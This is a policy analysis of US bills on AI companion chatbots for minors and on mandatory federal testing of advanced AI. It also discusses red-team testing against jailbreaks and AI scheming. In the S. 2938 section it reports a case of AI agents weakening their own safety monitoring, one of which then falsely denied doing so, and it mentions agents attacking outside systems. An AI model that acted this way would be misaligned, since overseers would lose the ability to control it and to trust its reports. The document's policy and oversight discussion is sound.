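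The bill leaves in place any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users, in keeping with Hawley's view of state regulation. A state law that let parents allow their children to use companions might not qualify. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills as of August and warned that a patchwork of rules would make compliance harder. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies are trying to influence those state rules and want exemptions for some of their key products.

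### What critics say, and what the rewrite answers

The committee answered the criticism about the bill's scope best. EFF had warned that the introduced version could reach search engines, customer-service bots and homework helpers, and that companies facing heavy fines would block teenagers. After the rewrite, EFF acknowledged that the bill was narrower but still worried about customer-service bots that respond sympathetically to frustrated customers. The bill seems unlikely to cover a bot that apologizes for a late parcel, because the bot would also have to simulate a relationship or emotional interaction. EFF's concern is more persuasive for general assistants.

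The bill only partly resolves the privacy objection. Fewer people would have to prove their age, and an app store could confirm that someone is an adult without the chatbot company seeing an identity document. But adults would still give up some anonymity to use a companion, and EFF pointed out that millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the stored data would become "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals." The bill's limits on keeping data would reduce that risk, though companies would have to keep some of the data or collect it again for repeated checks.

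The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, prefers a "child flag" that parents can switch on in a device's settings. As Ambrose explains, apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. This would spare adults from identity checks, but it would work only if parents turned on the flag and the law treated AI companions as age-restricted.

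Critics also argue that minors would lose something useful. According to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, young people use companions as tutors and coaches and to practice social skills, and most do not confuse them with friends. ITIF gave no figures for the last claim. EFF gave the example of a deployed military parent who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. Both groups object that the bill gives parents no say and treats a young child the same as a 17-year-old. The committee addressed neither objection.

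The sponsors answer that the harm calls for a clear rule. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes him on a "moral duty to enact bright-line rules". Blumenthal argued that companies had shown they could not be trusted to protect children voluntarily. Murphy claimed that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship, apparently misreading the poll Torney cited at the hearing.

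Before the committee's vote, Matthew and Maria Raine, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* quoted their criticism of proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents to keep kids safe." Doe's account of how little parental controls had done for her son is a good reason not to rely on parents alone, but it is weaker support for denying a parent any choice about a 17-year-old.

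The child-safety group Fairplay wanted a stronger definition of companions so that the bill would cover more of the chatbots now causing harm, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. It also wanted Congress to ban features that maximize engagement at the expense of young people's safety. Such a ban could help teenagers who get past an age check, whereas the GUARD Act's companion rules mostly concern who can use companions.

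### Would the courts allow it?

ITIF expects the companion ban to fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral. The Supreme Court's leading decision on online age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025). The Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

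Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that minors have no First Amendment right to such material, so the state may require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

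The decision supports the GUARD Act's sexual-content offense more than its companion ban, because most of what a companion writes is lawful for minors to read. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. A court following *Brown* would probably apply strict scrutiny to the companion ban, and might ask why parental consent or safer design would not be enough.

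The sponsors seem to have expected a constitutional challenge. Both versions include a finding that protecting children from these products is a "compelling governmental interest," a phrase from the strict scrutiny test. The committee also deleted the words "new expressive content" from the definition of a chatbot and added a clause to preserve the rest of the act if a court strikes down part of it.

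The bill's supporters could plausibly argue that it regulates how a product behaves toward a child rather than the ideas the product expresses, or that a chatbot's output is not protected speech at all. The first argument is vulnerable because deciding whether a chatbot is a companion involves looking at what it writes. On the second, the judge in Garcia's case had so far declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech, but this was one trial judge's ruling at an early stage of the case.

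In August 2025 the Court also let Mississippi enforce a broader law, which requires age checks and parental consent for social media, while judges consider the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that outcome but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A company challenging the GUARD Act might therefore have to comply for years before winning.

### A unanimous committee vote, and then rivals

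In December 2025, Senator Josh Hawley's office announced seven more cosponsors for the GUARD Act (*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). The bill eventually had 19 cosponsors, 13 of them Democrats and six Republicans. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, with parents watching, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

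Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reported that the vote was 22 to 0 and that Hawley had demanded an immediate floor vote from Senate Majority Leader John Thune and threatened to force one. Grassley reported the bill to the full Senate on May 11. The House companion is H.R. 8623, which K-12 Dive described as bipartisan.

Days before the committee's vote, Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act. It would require "family accounts" through which parents control how their children use chatbots, limit manipulative features, and ban targeted advertising to minors. OpenAI's approval, reported by Axios, gave the parents some reason to see the bill as the industry's preferred option. EFF, which had criticized the GUARD Act for giving parents no choice, opposed this bill as well. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin,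 2026), published by EFF, criticized it as a one-size-fits-all mandate that dictates how parents should exercise their choice.

Two more bills followed that summer:

- John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. It would set federal rules for chatbot providers on child safety, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
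- Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed in July to require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported.

The larger child-safety packages also took a milder approach to chatbots. The House passed its KIDS Act 267–117 on June 29. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), the bill would make chatbots disclose that they are AI and require age checks for online pornography. The House bill left out the duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, and Blumenthal urged House members to reject the House bill.

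The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package on August 5. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the package combined the duty of care with privacy safeguards and family accounts for chatbots, the approach Cruz and Schatz had proposed.

Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported in June that the White House had offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Such a deal would conflict with the GUARD Act's protection for state laws.

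By early December 2026, no floor vote on the GUARD Act had been reported in either chamber. Congress had returned from the elections with less than three weeks scheduled to finish its work. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) listed the defense bill and the farm bill among the priorities, but nothing on chatbots. Mollenkamp reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill did include a separate child-safety bill from Hawley and Durbin, which would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms.

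## The AI Risk Evaluation Act: mandatory federal testing of advanced AI

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025, a month before the GUARD Act. The bill would create a Department of Energy program to test the most powerful AI systems and forbid developers to release one unless they took part. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the bill with the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which put removing barriers to AI development ahead of safety rules.

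### Which systems and companies the bill covers

An advanced AI system is one that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed for each parameter and token, about two to make a prediction and four to correct the model.

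- A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill covers it.
- A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, about a third of the threshold, so the bill does not.

A model's total parameter count can overstate the computing needed to train it, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion per token would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, or 6% of the threshold. The estimate also leaves out later training, in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers, although the bill's wording probably includes it.

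Outsiders cannot reliably count the models now above the bill's threshold, since leading developers rarely publish the necessary figures. The Energy Department might have the same problem because the bill does not require companies to register their training runs.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* pointed out that better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a matching increase in compute, so some risky systems may fall below the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, through the same process as a bill. This would prevent the department from widening its own reach, but also from responding quickly if the threshold became a poor guide to risk.

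The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A small firm that adapted someone else's open model could qualify, because the bill doesn't define "substantially modifies" or exempt small firms.

### Taking part is not the same as passing

A developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the energy secretary whatever the program needs. That may include the system's code, training data, weights and architecture, and details of how the company trained it. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without meeting both duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

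S. 2938 contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release. A developer that took part in the testing and supplied the requested information could release a model that had done badly. Some press reports nevertheless described the program as an approval process. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that models would have to meet "required safety criteria," and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval before deployment." Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 outline would have required a license, but S. 2938 would only require the department to recommend licensing requirements to Congress later.

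Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, nevertheless called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," according to Reason. The text gives him some support, because it does not define participation or set a deadline for finishing the tests. The department could therefore argue that a company had to wait for them. A deadline would remove much of this uncertainty.

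The bill also lacks a transition period. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, but the bill does not delay the deployment ban. Read literally, it would require developers to join a program that did not yet exist.

Under the bill, deployment includes openly releasing a model's weights and selling access to the model, but not use by the developer's own staff. MIRI, a research institute that works on catastrophic AI risk, praised the bill in its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). But it regretted that companies would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or used it internally, since a dangerous system could do harm before its release.

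The gap is a little smaller than that criticism implies. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, and a developer's duty to answer requests does not depend on deployment. The department could therefore demand information about a model that only employees were using, at least once its training had passed 10^26 operations, though it would need to know enough about the model to ask.

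### What the tests would look for

The program would offer standardized and classified testing. Its red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. Their attacks would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that the department expected in the real world. The program would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible.

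Each participant would receive a report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified. Blumenthal said the program would give the public the information it needs, but the bill does not require the department to publish anything, and the department could not simply release classified results.

The tests are meant to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents." These include loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Red teams can test a model for deception or hacking ability, but they cannot determine in a laboratory whether it will put truck drivers out of work.

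The bill defines loss of control broadly. The definition lists seven kinds of behavior, and only the last mentions harm to humanity. The first is an AI system behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming," which could describe a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 is a more serious test of the bill's definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported two cases in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The bill's definition of loss of control covers subverting oversight, whatever the motive. It is less clear whether the denial was scheming, since a false statement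 can be a mistake.

No company would be fined because its model had an adverse incident, so the broad definition would mainly affect the quality of the data. If the department counted every disobeyed instruction, nearly every model would have a likelihood of an adverse incident close to 100%, and Congress would learn little about which models were dangerous. To prevent this, the testers would have to grade incidents by severity, which the bill does not tell them to do.

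The bill also would not have required OpenAI to report the monitoring incident. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has argued that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough," and that lawmakers should add reporting of adverse events. Annual updates to Congress would be a slow substitute for such reporting.

### Superintelligence and the plan for Congress

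Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed proposal for permanent federal oversight. If the program took its full 90 days to begin, the department would have 270 days to test models and draw conclusions. The proposal would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, along with any new agency or funding needed. The secretary would update the proposal at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

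The department would also help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that someone could easily modify to meet all three criteria would also count.

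If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Reason called this ominous, while MIRI welcomed it as evidence that the senators took superintelligence seriously. The clause lets the department propose options but gives it no power to take over a company.

### Arguments over the program

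*Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, by MacKenzie, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supported the bill and argued that Congress needs to get serious about overseeing AI if developers are right that it could surpass human intelligence. MIRI emphasized that officials would see the most advanced systems before the public did, and that the department would build up a staff able to assess them. MIRI also wanted the plan to address international agreements, since superintelligence developed abroad would be just as dangerous.

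The most persuasive part of this case is that Congress has little evidence of its own about these systems. The program could supply some before lawmakers commit to licensing or any other policy. But it would need skilled testers and a lot of computing power, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that the bill provides no new funding.

Reason objected that developers would spend time and money on compliance that could otherwise go toward keeping the American lead in AI, but it did not estimate the cost. Preparing documents would probably add little to the cost of an expensive training run, but an open-ended wait for test results could add a lot.

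Handing over a model's weights creates a different risk, because a second copy in government hands would give spies another target. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's controls. The department has long experience with nuclear secrets, and testing on the developer's premises might avoid the need for a copy, but the bill does not require on-site testing or set any security rules for weights and trade secrets.

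The choice of the Energy Department is easier to defend because the department runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and conducts national security research. Biometric Update expected industry and civil-liberties advocates to question why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should oversee AI releases.

### A year in the Commerce Committee

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. As of June, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the referral as the latest action, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored the bill.

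AI agents attacked outside computer systems that summer, giving the sponsors a new argument for the bill. In September Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). He and Blumenthal then asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. In their letter, quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they warned that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed burdensome regulation, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

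On September 30 Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee that he also chairs. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Blumenthal used it to urge support for the bill. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, recommended that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use, the stages at which S. 2938 is weakest. Most of the Republicans present were more concerned about falling behind China.

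Meanwhile, Hawley was planning another bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal hacking penalties apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. S. 2938 would not compensate anyone whose systems an agent had damaged.

### Testing without the act

While the bill was pending, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

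But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The government thus exercised more control over releases than S. 2938 would give it, under fewer published rules. Under the bill, developers would at least know which models were covered and what they had to do. The Commerce Department could still use export controls, because the bill does not restrict them.

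On September 29 Trump and technology executives signed commitments to internal controls and audits. The document includes the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In December six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These audits may begin sooner than any federal program, but companies would choose their own auditors, whereas S. 2938 would put government testers in charge.

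Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the GUARD Act, proposed mandatory government access to frontier models in July. His bill defined these models by their capabilities, including after modification, rather than by training compute (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This would cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) their weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Changes after testing would be voluntary. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* described the arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing, which would also be a fair description of S. 2938.

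Warner's next bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would go further by creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would adopt safety plans and give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. OpenAI's monitoring failure might have fallen under that rule.

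Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 29, and Cruz objected. According to Roll Call, Cruz argued that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner would keep trying.

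Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed even stronger powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would cover companies' internal use of models, which S. 2938 largely does not regulate. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they govern.

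| Proposal or arrangement | Government access before release | Power if a model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory, with no set period | Report the risks and recommend safeguards |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No licensing power, although the Commerce Department separately used export controls |
| Warner's July bill | Mandatory, at least 21 days | Offer guidance that developers may decline |
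| Warner's September bill | Mandatory, at least 45 days | Enforce technical standards |
| Amodei's plan | Mandatory outside testing | Block risky training |

Cruz had been negotiating his own catastrophic-risk bill with Klobuchar and Senate Majority Leader John Thune. Senators had discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote on that bill would have to wait until after the election. As of early December, no committee vote on S. 2938 had been reported either.
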